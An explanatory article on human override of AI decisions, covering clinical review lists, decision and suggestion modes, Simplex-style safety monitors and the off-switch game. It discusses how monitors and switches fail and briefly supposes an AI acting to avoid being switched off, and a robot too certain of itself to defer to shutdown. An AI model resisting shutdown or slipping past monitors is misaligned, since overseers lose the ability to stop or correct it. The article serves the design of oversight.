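# Human override of AI decisions as a safeguard: switching an AI from deciding to suggesting, or off

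## What it means to override, downgrade or switch off an AI

Human override is a person's power to reject an AI system's output, or to remove the system from a task while it is running. Hospitals, regulators and engineers count it among the main safeguards against AI error because they consider a machine less dangerous if someone can stop it. Much of the evidence on whether override works comes from medicine, particularly from clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or recommendations about a particular patient.

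An *override* is when a person rejects or replaces one output of an AI system. For example, a hospital might run a model over its patients' records every morning and send the patients it flags as high risk to a clinical review. One morning the model doesn't flag a woman who the ward doctor thinks is getting worse, so the doctor adds her to the review list. The model keeps running, every other patient's flag stands, and the model may well leave the same woman out again the next day.

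The doctor could also override in the other direction, by removing a flagged patient from the list. The two acts may look alike in the software, but their effects on patients are quite different. Adding a patient by mistake leads to one unnecessary review for the hospital, whereas a patient who is wrongly removed misses a review she needed.

A model is in *decision mode* if its output takes effect unless a person stops it, as when the hospital's booking system takes the model's list and schedules the reviews by itself. It is in *suggestion mode* if its output takes effect only when a person acts on it, as when the list appears on a screen and a doctor has to order each review. If the doctor is too busy to open the list, every flagged review goes ahead in decision mode and none does in suggestion mode. So suggestion mode is not automatically the cautious setting, although people often talk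 as if it were.

A *mode switch* is a control that moves the model between decision mode, suggestion mode and off while the system is in use. Going from decision to suggestion is a downgrade. When the model is off, it flags no patients, and something else has to pick the patients for review, such as the doctors' own judgement on their rounds or an older paper score. Whatever takes over the task is the *fallback*. After a single override, the fallback is the doctor who made it.

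Usually one person overrides an AI's decision and another switches its mode, and they need to know different things. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. A radiologist who spots a wrong result changes the report for that patient. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many patients, and a clinical lead can suspend the tool for the conditions it handles badly and report the problem to the vendor. The radiologist has to be right about one scan, whereas the clinical lead has to be right about the tool and about how well the department will read scans without it.

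Two numbers describe how well people use the power to override an AI. The *catch rate* is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that they override, and the *needless override rate* is the share of its right outputs that they override. Neither number means much without the other, because a doctor who rejected every output would have a perfect catch rate but would also reject all the right ones. A hospital can't work out either rate just by counting overrides, because it also has to find out afterwards which of the AI's outputs were right.

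### Where the proposal comes from

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) explicitly state in *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* that engineers should build AI components this way. The team worked at Data61, part of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Between February and April 2021 they interviewed 21 CSIRO scientists and engineers for 22 to 59 minutes each. Ten worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity and five in land and water. The team gave each interviewee a summary of the Australian Government's eight voluntary AI ethics principles beforehand, and later sorted the transcripts by principle. Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews. Contestability, the principle that people should have a timely way to challenge a system's use or its output, came up in eight.

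The study's proposal, in Finding 8, is for architects to build the AI component so that staff can switch it off at run time or change it from decision mode to suggestion mode. The reasoning is roughly that AI is uncertain and often hard to explain, which makes a detailed risk assessment difficult. One interviewee (P12), thinking of systems that change over time, asked, "When do you have a complete assessment really?" If nobody can finish the assessment before launch, it makes sense to keep the decision to use AI open after launch.

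Another interviewee, P18, gave a clinical example close to the case of the woman on the ward. A system flagged high-risk patients for further clinical review, and a defined process let clinicians refer patients it had not flagged. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021), which reports on the same 21 interviews, classifies this example under contestability.

The arrangement is sensible, but it supports only part of Finding 8. P18 described an override but no mode switch, and neither of the two interviewees quoted in support of the finding mentions a component that anyone had moved from deciding to suggesting. The clinicians in the example also use the override only to add patients, so the worst result is a wasted review. The example lets clinicians contest the output, but gives no such power to the patient, who has the most at stake.

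Lu and colleagues credit the design with increased safety, contestability and autonomy, but they measured none of these. Nobody counted how many patients P18's clinicians added, or how many of those turned out to need the review. Another interviewee, P15, described a log that would allow such a check by recording what the system suggested, what users chose instead and what happened, so that the results could be compared. Interviews with developers could not show whether the design had these benefits, and the interviews all came from one organisation, a limit that Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Their design is best read as a proposal with a plausible rationale. In *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) later described it as a reusable pattern, the AI mode switcher.

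### What the overseer is supposed to achieve

Whether an override succeeds depends on what the hospital wanted from it. Gaube and colleagues treat human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervening, and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Overriding, downgrading and switching off an AI are all forms of intervening. They distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the last.

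The least demanding form of override is *handover*, in which staff take over because the model has failed outright or cannot handle a particular kind of patient. Staff need to know that this has happened and understand the situation well enough to carry on safely, but they don't need to be better than the model under normal conditions.

*Error detection* is harder. The model is running normally but has got one patient wrong, and the doctor has to pick out that patient from all the ones it got right, even though the screen may show no sign of a fault.

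The third aim, which Gaube and colleagues call *synergy*, is for the doctor and the model together to do better than either would alone. This requires the doctor to override the model's wrong outputs and leave the right ones in place. Error detection needs a high catch rate, synergy also needs a low needless override rate, and handover hardly depends on either rate.

People who argue about human override often have different aims in mind. A hospital may install a switch so that a person can take over from the AI, then describe it to patients as if it made the person and the AI perform better together than either would alone.

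### Three answers to whether override is a safeguard

Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, see override as a necessary last defence and want it to be a structural requirement for diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa. In tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, they write, software may classify a patient's chest X-ray without a radiologist or clinical officer reviewing the result before the next step. If the software misses the disease, the patient goes home untreated and can infect others, and has had no formal way to ask for a human check. But these programmes use the software because radiologists are scarce, so they lack the people who would do the overriding.

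Another version of this view rests on responsibility rather than on catching errors, so it could be right even if clinicians' overrides saved nobody. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman hold that a clinician must stay accountable for treatment decisions even where AI surpasses doctors at diagnosis, because an AI cannot accept risk or own the outcome.

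A second view is that override is mostly a formality. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, the doctor has to document and justify the choice, reassure the patient, and face liability for a delayed diagnosis if the tool proves right, so agreeing is easier. Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, cites a *Lancet* viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, who call such oversight "symbolic reassurance". Better AI may not help. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) points out that more capable systems can make the remaining harmful errors harder to detect.

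The third view is that override does harm once the AI is the better decider. Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued this in *JAMA* in August 2026. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out their evidence, which includes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. Combining the two improved on people alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI alone was better. The co-authors concede that most of the medical evidence comes from simulated cases, and two of them have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Their argument is about correcting a working AI case by case. It has much less force against switching off a model after its data feed breaks, because a broken model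 is no longer the better decider.

The second and third views can both be true of the same doctor, though they seem incompatible because doctors who hardly ever override cannot do much damage by overriding. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who reject correct AI outputs in favour of their first impression and accept incorrect ones that agree with it. These physicians have a low catch rate and a high needless override rate, which is the worst combination of the two.

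### What has to hold for an override to protect anyone

The doctor's power to override the model can help the woman it left out only if five things go right.

An override control has to work when someone uses it. One interviewee, P12, described a drone whose remote pilot flicks the switch to disable the autonomous system and gets no response. Lu and colleagues give a failed radio link as one possible cause. In a hospital, the equivalent might be a review list that the booking software overwrites an hour later.

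The doctor also has to notice the error. A missing flag is easy to overlook, and automation bias makes this more likely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the automation did not flag.

The doctor's decision then has to be better than the one it replaces. A doctor can correctly see that a risk score is inaccurate and still choose the wrong treatment.

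The fallback has to be safe. This requirement adds little when a doctor overrides a single decision, because the doctor is the fallback. It matters a great deal when the hospital turns the model off, because hundreds of patients then depend on whatever other means the hospital has of finding the sick ones. Lu and colleagues list the quality of the non-AI component as a limitation of their pattern.

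Finally, the doctor must have the authority and time to change the list, and must not face a penalty so heavy that it makes more sense to stay silent.

Because all five links have to hold, their probabilities multiply. If each link holds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones have held, the override protects the patient in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the cases where the model is wrong. If doctors notice only three errors in ten and the other links stay the same, the figure falls to about 20%, and a switch that never failed would raise it only to about 22%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a hospital gains little by perfecting the switch when another link is much weaker.

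Other writers have drawn up similar lists. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists causal power over the system, epistemic access (knowing enough about what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary whose conditions are knowledge of the system, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene. Both lists concentrate on the overseer. Neither has a separate entry for whether the new decision is better than the old one or for how the intervention leaves the hospital, so an overseer could meet every condition on either list and still make the patient worse off.

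Some links are also easier to check than others. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) anticipates that tests under the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, will range from simple checklists to experiments on whether the oversight works. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that the switch exists and that the doctor's job description includes permission to use it. It takes an experiment to find out whether doctors notice the model's errors and whether they then make better decisions than it did.

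## How override is built into a system

A hospital that wants people to be able to override its AI has to decide when they can step in, how much one override covers, whether staff can make the AI less cautious as well as more cautious, who is allowed to override it, what happens if nobody responds, and what the software records. Each option can fail in its own way, and a choice that works on a hospital ward may be a bad one for a car.

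### When the person can step in

In suggestion mode, the slowest arrangement, the AI does not act until a person approves. A coding agent works this way when its settings make it ask before running a command. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of factory software that predicts from pressure fluctuations that a pump needs replacing. Before the repair order goes out, someone checks whether the pump is likely to fail and whether a new one is worth the cost. Such software often raises false alarms when it is new, so the check can prevent many unnecessary repairs. The check fails when requests arrive faster than people can consider them. Staff then either approve requests unread or let them pile up while a failing pump keeps running.

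A veto window takes less work than approving each output. The AI's output takes effect after a delay unless someone stops it, so the hospital's booking software might hold the morning's list until noon and then schedule whatever is still on it. But the window protects patients only if someone checks the list before noon. If nobody does, as can happen on a bad morning, the system is fully automatic apart from the delay.

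The last option is to let the AI act and reverse the result afterwards. This suits mistakes that are easy to undo, such as wrongly booking a review for next week. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, warns that some changes an AI system makes to its surroundings are irreversible. A hospital can restore yesterday's medication list in seconds, but it can't take back a dose the patient has swallowed. That is one reason prescribing software interrupts orders before they go through, with soft stops the clinician can dismiss and hard stops that block the order.

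### How much one override covers, and in which direction

The narrowest override rejects a single output. Suppose the ward's model keeps missing patients who take a drug that slows the heart. The doctor can add these patients by hand, but has to do it again every morning. Microsoft's *Pattern 9A*, design guidance for software that sorts items into categories, warns that repeated corrections can be more work for users than doing the task themselves, and suggests letting them turn the feature off.

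Disabling the whole model stops the repeated error but also loses everything the model does well. The hospital could instead suspend it only for patients on that drug. This is often the best option, but it works only if the software was built to let staff exclude a group of patients, and if ward staff remember which patients the model no longer covers.

Herrmann also wants people to be able to intervene separately in what the AI senses, what it decides and what it does. If the model has the wrong blood pressure for a patient, the doctor should be able to correct the reading and let the model recalculate. If the doctor can only cancel the resulting booking, the model may make another one from the same wrong reading.

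Designers also have to decide whether people can override the AI in one direction or both. If staff can only add patients to the review list, as in P18's example, a single bad override does little damage. But every override makes the list longer and staff can't shorten it, so eventually the sickest patients wait behind people who didn't need a review. Letting staff remove patients too keeps the list short, but they might remove someone who needed a review.

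Which direction of override counts as cautious depends on who bears the harm. ISO/IEC describe a credit system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant won't repay, and they point out that this failure doesn't mean the system has entered an unsafe state. The bank would probably agree. The applicant probably wouldn't, because the error may have lost them a house. A rule that let loan officers add refusals but never reverse them would be cautious only from the bank's point of view.

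### Who holds the switch, and what happens if nobody uses it

The person using an AI can react faster than a supervisor who watches for patterns across many cases. Herrmann argues that managers should set who can start which kind of intervention and under what conditions, and illustrates the need for limits with an office coffee machine. If someone turns the knob for a larger cup, the next person should still get the usual amount. A similar problem would arise on a ward if a doctor lowered the model's risk threshold for one difficult patient and left it there for the night shift without telling them.

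Giving only senior staff control of the switch avoids this, but a night doctor may then watch the model go wrong on patient after patient while the only person who can suspend it is asleep at home. A reasonable compromise is to let any ward doctor switch the model from deciding to suggesting, but let only the clinical lead switch it back. This assumes that switching a sound model to suggesting does less harm than leaving a faulty one to decide, which isn't true on a ward where nobody has time to read suggestions.

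Designers also have to decide what the software does when nobody responds to a request. It can go ahead, take no further action, pass the request to someone else or put the system in a holding position. Passing an unanswered flag to a second doctor after two hours works unless that doctor is already receiving the unanswered flags from every other ward. In a moving car, the software can't simply stop acting, because the car would keep moving with nobody steering it. Designers can only find out whether a default is safe by testing it with nobody responding.

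### What the software records

An interviewee (P2) in the study by Lu and colleagues wanted a log that nobody can alter, because people may tamper with logs after something goes wrong. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proposes an "ethical black box" that stores critical data as evidence, and gives privacy as its drawback. Herrmann says employees should also leave comments on why they intervened.

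A hospital can't work out a catch rate from overrides alone, so the log also needs to record the outputs that staff didn't override, what later happened to the patient, and which mode the model was in at the time. The written reasons will probably be the weakest part, because staff who have to give one during a night shift tend to write only "clinical judgement".

People who took no part in an override may also need the record of it. In another of Herrmann's examples, the owner of a smart home overrides an alarm, and the security service has to be able to check that the override came from someone who lives there.

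### The AI mode switcher

CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern in the agency's catalogue, combines several of these choices in one component that lets the user or operator decide at the moment of use whether to use AI.

A built-in guard first checks that the situation falls within predefined conditions, such as the AI's intended domain and the limits of its competence. For example, a model that a hospital had tested only on adults would not run for a child. If the case passes, the AI makes its decision, and the system either carries it out automatically or, in critical situations, sends it to a human expert who can approve or override it. If the decision turns out badly, a person can return the system to its earlier state. CSIRO call this step a "fallback", although it undoes the decision and something else still has to do the task. The user or operator can also shut down the AI component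 at any time, for example with a kill switch.

The last part is a recourse channel, where end users and operators can ask questions, complain, or report failures and near misses. Patients at a hospital that uses the model are arguably neither end users nor operators, so the hospital has to open the channel to them if it wants to hear from them.

Applied to the ward's review list, a mode switcher might work like this:

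```
mode = SUGGEST

each morning, for each patient:
    if mode is OFF, or the guard finds the patient outside the model's limits:
        the ward doctor screens the patient with the paper score
    otherwise:
        run the model
        if mode is SUGGEST:
            show the result; book a review only if a doctor orders it
        if mode is DECIDE:
            hold any flag until noon; then book the review
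            unless a doctor has cancelled it
    in every mode, a doctor can add a review or cancel one
    record the mode, the result, the doctor's action and the reason

when someone asks for a new mode:
    DECIDE to SUGGEST, or any mode to OFF: any ward doctor can do this
    OFF to SUGGEST, or any mode to DECIDE: only the clinical lead can
    give every flag still waiting to a doctor
    tell the booking software which mode now applies
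    if the booking software does not confirm within one minute:
        block all automatic bookings and phone the clinical lead
    show the new mode on every screen in the ward
```

Designers are most likely to make mistakes in the part of the system that changes the mode. If a doctor downgrades the model at half past eleven, some reviews are still pending until noon. Deleting them would lose the ones the model got right, and letting them through would defeat the purpose of the downgrade, so someone has to check them. The change also isn't complete until the booking software confirms it, because that software is what directly affects patients.

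CSIRO lists two drawbacks. The system depends on its non-AI parts, in this case the paper score and the doctor using it. The pattern may also be a poor fit for real-time or near real-time systems, because repeatedly switching the AI on and off can hurt performance.

The known uses listed for the AI mode switcher are a bit surprising, because all three are vehicles. Tesla drivers can turn individual Autopilot features on or off and override them while driving. Safety drivers can override Waymo's automated driving system. A staff member sits in Baidu's autonomous minibus and can switch it to manual driving by braking. In Lu and colleagues' first list of patterns, from 2021, these vehicles were examples of a separate "decision mode switcher", and the examples of an "AI mode switcher" were Siri and the recommendations on YouTube and Amazon. The current entry keeps the name "AI mode switcher"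 but uses the vehicle examples.

The vehicles don't quite contradict the warning, because a driver can brake in an instant but could not keep up with approving every steering command. But all three examples rely on an attentive person in the vehicle, so they provide little evidence about a car with nobody at the wheel.

They also don't show that the pattern prevents accidents. Lu, Zhu and colleagues compiled the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2023) from 205 academic items and 69 items of "grey" literature, such as company web pages, and found some of the known uses through extra manual searches. That is decent evidence that engineers build systems this way. CSIRO lists increased trust as a benefit, since users can switch off an AI they don't trust. But someone who trusts the AI more because of the switch may watch it less closely, which could reduce safety.

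### When software triggers the downgrade

The built-in guard already takes one decision away from people, and other designs go much further. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, software decides when to switch control from a complex component to a simple one. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, explains that the aim is to combine the complex algorithm's features with the simple one's safety.

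*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the three parts of the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller does the job but isn't guaranteed to be safe. A safe controller is simple and can handle situations that might otherwise turn dangerous. A monitor switches control between the two, using a rule that engineers have to design for each system. Engineers originally used this arrangement to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It suits machine learning for the same reason, since nobody can fully verify the learned part.

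The monitor has to act before the system reaches the limit, while the safe controller can still recover. Take a vehicle approaching an obstacle at speed *v*, with brakes that slow it at a rate *a*. If the handover takes *t* seconds, the monitor must switch while the distance to the obstacle is still at least

*vt* + *v*²/2*a*

At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop once the brakes are on. A handover that takes a tenth of a second adds 2 metres. A person who needs two seconds to notice and react adds 40 metres, which doubles the stopping distance. These figures are illustrative, but delays like this are why engineers avoid leaving this kind of override to a human if they can.

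Real monitors do a harder version of the same calculation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes methods that calculate, within the computing time available, which states the system could reach next. The safe controller can be less capable than the one it replaces. A delivery drone's safe controller might only be able to land, which makes it much easier to verify than one that can deliver a parcel.

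Aviation has used related designs for decades. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated primary flight controller and an older secondary one based on the 747's, according to *Using simplicity to control complexity*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides on Sha's work. *GURU* (2026) lists more recent work that applies this approach, called run-time assurance, to flight control and spacecraft. Aviation guidance also puts learned components through a development process with independent verification, and the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still working on a joint standard for that process.

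It helps that the two controllers on the 777 are different. *GURU* cites experience in nuclear power, where the main worry about digital controls is a software fault that appears in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. A hospital that replaced its model with an older version trained on the same faulty data would not have that defence.

A software monitor can check every output, at any hour, and react faster than any person. It can also detect faults that a doctor on the ward can't. If the laboratory feed breaks and the model starts treating missing blood results as normal, each patient's score may still look plausible, but a monitor that counts missing values would flag the problem immediately.

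A monitor can only check measurable limits that someone has written down. According to the *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing vehicle monitors mainly cover collisions, drivable areas and whether a manoeuvre is possible. A car could pass all of those checks and still take a route that leaves it without enough budget to reach its next checkpoint. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) finds a similar gap in cloud computing, where an AI agent may propose a valid command that does the wrong thing, such as deleting a database the company still needs.

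The doctor who thinks a patient is getting worse is catching an error of this kind. No sensor reading has crossed a limit, but the doctor has noticed that the patient is quieter than yesterday. Probably nobody has written a rule for that, and such a rule would probably set off false alarms for many other patients.

Like people, monitors can intervene needlessly. If a designer sets the limits too tightly, the system spends much of its time on the fallback, and staff may look for ways to turn the monitor off. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a variant called Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary handovers.

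For most systems, it makes sense to let both software and people override the AI. Software can downgrade the AI as soon as a measured value nears its limit, and people can override it for reasons nobody anticipated. Restoring decision mode after a fault is better left to a person, because readings may return to normal before anyone has found out what went wrong.

### When the switch itself fails

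All of this assumes that the switch works. With P12's unresponsive drone, the pilot is formally in charge of an aircraft they cannot control. P12 raised this with Lu and colleagues as a question about responsibility, not as an accident that had happened.

ISO/IEC call this the "out of control state", in which a system can't receive or carry out feasible instructions. The causes they list include interrupted communication, defects, resource shortages and security problems. They require a controllable system to show its state to whoever controls it, and to accept and carry out their instructions. P12's drone would fail the second requirement. A hospital system would fail the first if its dashboard showed "off" while the booking software was still working through the model's list. This may be worse, because nobody would know to look for another way to stop the system.

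ISO/IEC note that a system that fails to reach a new state can return to its original one, then either try again or stay there. This isn't always safe, even if the system retries, because when someone is trying to turn off a faulty AI, returning to the original state leaves that AI making the decisions.

Some of these failures have fairly simple remedies. A drone can require a regular signal from the pilot and land by itself when the signal stops, so that a dead radio link triggers the downgrade. The drawback is that a brief loss of signal may make the drone land somewhere inconvenient. A hospital can put a switch in the booking software as well as in the model, so that staff can block the model's output even if the model keeps running. Keeping the switch out of the model's reach would also help if the model acted to avoid being switched off.

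ISO/IEC also classify uncertain states as unsafe. This rule is strict but good for handovers. If a hospital has just switched a model to suggestion mode and the doctor thinks it is still booking reviews, patients won't get their reviews, even though the doctor and the model are both doing what the system was designed for them to do.

### Pausing without switching off

An off switch can work as designed and still cause harm, because people forget they have used it. Herrmann describes trucks with a brake assistant that prevents rear-end collisions. Cars joining a motorway sometimes cut in close enough to trigger it, so some drivers turn it off near the entry and then forget to turn it on again, which leaves the truck without that protection for the rest of the journey.

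Herrmann proposes an intervention button that pauses the assistant for a set time and signals when it comes back. This is the central idea of "intervenability". An intervention is temporary and the AI keeps running in the background, so it differs from an emergency stop and from a permanent change to the system. If drivers press the button at every motorway entry, this suggests that the assistant itself needs changing.

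The timer suits the truck because the brake assistant works properly and only the situation is unusual. It would work poorly for a hospital model with a broken data feed, because the model would switch back on after an hour with the same fault. A pause should end automatically when the situation was the only problem, but a system suspended for a fault should stay suspended until someone has checked the repair.

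Interventions also vary in how much thought they require. Herrmann arranges them in six levels. At the lowest level, a user of a warehouse system holds back one order until a storm has passed. At higher levels, users change data or rules, experiment, or alter how the system will treat future cases. At the highest level, they hold an order that other deliveries depend on and have to think through the effects on all of them. A busy doctor can probably manage a lowest-level intervention between two patients, but shouldn't have to attempt a highest-level one in that time.

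Herrmann then lists requirements for the controls. People must have enough information to judge whether and how to intervene, without remembering what state the system was in before. They must be able to reach the controls quickly, end the intervention quickly and undo its effects if necessary. Everyone affected, including people who didn't start the intervention, must be able to see when it begins and ends and who is in control in the meantime. These requirements are sensible, and the forgotten brake assistant doesn't meet at least one of them. But Herrmann acknowledges that no empirical studies have derived such requirements and nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind to test. The six levels come from a psychological theory about how people plan their actions.

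One of Herrmann's suggestions would limit human override by letting the system end an intervention if continuing it might lead to danger. For example, a truck's brake assistant could reasonably turn itself back on if the driver has paused it and is about to hit the car in front. The driver would then no longer have the final decision, and whether that is an improvement depends on how often the assistant is right when the driver is wrong.

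## When the right to override makes outcomes better

Letting people override an AI improves outcomes if they prevent more harm by correcting its errors than they cause by rejecting its correct outputs. That depends heavily on how often the AI is right, so a safeguard that improves outcomes with a mediocre model can worsen them with a very good one.

### Weighing corrected errors against needless overrides

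Suppose a hospital runs a model in decision mode and wants to know whether to let doctors override it. Let *a* be the share of the model's outputs that are right, *r* the doctors' catch rate and *f* their needless override rate. Let *q* be the chance that the doctors' own decision is right when they override a wrong output. A wrong output that goes through does harm *H*, and a needless override does harm *N*.

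A share 1 − *a* of the outputs is wrong. The doctors catch a share *r* of those and replace a share *q* of the caught ones with something right, which on average prevents (1 − *a*)·*r*·*q*·*H* of harm per output. They also override a share *f* of the right outputs, which costs *a*·*f*·*N*. The net gain over the AI alone is

(1 − *a*)·*r*·*q*·*H* − *a*·*f*·*N*

If this is positive, patients are better off on average because doctors can override the AI. The formula slightly overstates the benefit, because it leaves out the time doctors spend checking and assumes that replacing one wrong decision with another does no extra harm.

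In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) showed 38 intensive care doctors an AI's drug doses for simulated patients, and measured a catch rate of 83% and a needless override rate of 29%. If the doctors' replacement doses are always right (*q* = 1) and the two kinds of mistake do equal harm, override helps only when 0.83(1 − *a*) is greater than 0.29*a*, which means the AI is right in fewer than about 74% of cases.

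The table shows what the same doctors would do with better and worse models.

| Share of AI outputs that are right | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Needless overrides per 1,000 outputs | How many times worse a missed error must be for override to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 332 | 174 | 0.5 |
| 74% | 216 | 215 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 83 | 261 | 3.1 |
| 95% | 42 | 276 | 6.6 |
| 99% | 8 | 287 | 35 |

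The doctors are equally good in every row. As the model improves, they have fewer errors to catch and more right outputs to reject by mistake. If a needless override does as much harm as a missed error, they would have to cut their needless override rate from 29% to about 4% to do as well as a model that is right 95% of the time, and to less than 1% for one that is right 99% of the time. Their catch rate would probably fall as the model improves, since the remaining errors tend to be harder to spot.

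The quality of the decision that replaces the AI's matters as much as the catch rate. If the doctors' decision is right only half the time, override stops improving outcomes once the AI is right in about 59% of cases. If the AI is right in 95% of cases, override improves outcomes only if a missed error is more than about 13 times as bad as a needless override.

A ratio like that is quite plausible for some tasks. Even 35 to 1 might be realistic where doctors can only add patients to a review list, so keeping that kind of override could make sense with a very accurate model.

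The 74% figure also probably overstates how much harm needless overrides do. A doctor who stops a safe dose may replace it with another safe dose. In the simulation, doctors prescribed widely different doses for the same patient before seeing the AI's suggestion, and nobody knows the best dose for a given sepsis patient. If only one needless override in ten does as much harm as a missed error and the other nine do none, *N* is a tenth of *H*, and override improves outcomes until the AI is right in about 97% of cases. On the other hand, the unsafe doses in the experiment were extreme, and doctors would presumably catch a smaller share of less obvious errors.

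### The broken leg

The classic argument for override comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In his example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The formula may be excellent, but it doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data.

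By 1954 about 20 studies had compared clinicians with statistical formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in every one. Meehl defended overriding a formula only in exceptional cases, such as when it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight but he has just broken his leg. That fact justifies an override because it is decisive and easy to verify. The same is true when a doctor learns that a low blood pressure reading came from a loose cuff.

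Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied to the argument in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). They accepted that broken legs exist, but argued that people see too many of them. When clinicians know the formula's prediction and are free to depart from it, their wrong departures outnumber their right ones, so they would do better to follow it every time. Dawes and his colleagues thought clinicians might gain an advantage by departing less often, but said researchers had not yet tested this properly.

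When exceptions are rare, even someone who is good at spotting them can be wrong in most of their overrides. In an invented example, one patient in 100 is an exception for whom the AI's decision should be overridden. A doctor recognises nine in ten of these exceptions, but also mistakenly sees one in 5% of the other patients. Among 1,000 patients, the doctor makes 9 correct overrides and about 50 wrong ones.

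People often know things that the algorithm doesn't. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University, which estimated that advisers had plausibly used context from outside the algorithm to target about two-thirds of their interventions. But not every disagreement with an algorithm is based on such knowledge. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much emphasis on a family's history and on particular risk factors.

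A caseworker who knows that a violent partner moved out last week has a fact that the score lacks, which makes this a "broken leg" case. A caseworker who thinks that old referrals should count for less is disputing how much weight to give information the algorithm already has. That can be a good reason to disagree, but statistical formulas are usually better than people at choosing weights.

### The off-switch game

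*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a more general analysis of the value of being able to stop a machine. In its model, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person, but it doesn't know the exact value of *U*. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Being off is worth zero. The robot aims to do what is best for the person.

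For example, suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If the robot just acts, the expected value is 8 − 4 = 4. If it waits for a person who always knows which case it is, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so the expected value is 8 and the off switch adds 4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The reasoning is the same as for free information, which can't hurt someone who uses it well.

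Real people make mistakes. If the person has the catch rate and needless override rate from intensive care, the switch prevents 0.83 × 4 = 3.32 of expected harm and loses 0.29 × 8 = 2.32 of expected benefit, so it is worth only 1. This uses the hospital formula with *a* = 0.8, *H* = 20, *N* = 10 and *q* = 1. If the chance that the action is good rises to 95%, the switch is worth about −1.9, and the person would be better off if the robot didn't wait.

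Human override improves outcomes only if people override a larger share of the AI's wrong decisions than of its right ones, by a large enough margin to make up for the right ones being more common. A person who overrides right and wrong decisions at the same rate is no more useful than a random shutdown, which can't beat the AI's own best guess, however many errors it happens to stop.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive the value of waiting when *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

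Δ = *σ*²·E[*π*′] − |*μ*|·Pr(*C*)

Here *π* is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and *π*′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better. *C* is the event that the person overturns the robot's best guess. The term with *σ*² is large when the robot's uncertainty is high and the person's choices closely follow what the action is really worth. The term with |*μ*| is the loss the person's interventions would cause if they were random. So the option to stop a machine is valuable to the extent that the person has information the machine lacks and reliably acts on it.

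Sometimes the right to override makes outcomes worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The toddler shouldn't have an off switch, because there is little doubt about what the car should do, and the toddler wouldn't understand a fault or know how to respond to one.

The calculation also depends on an accurate estimate of the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is certain of its own judgement will wait only for a person who never errs, even if the robot is wrong. Designers could make it wait more often by exaggerating its uncertainty, but that would make it less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's irrationality. A hospital would be wise to estimate the value of override from records of patient outcomes rather than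 from its model's confidence.

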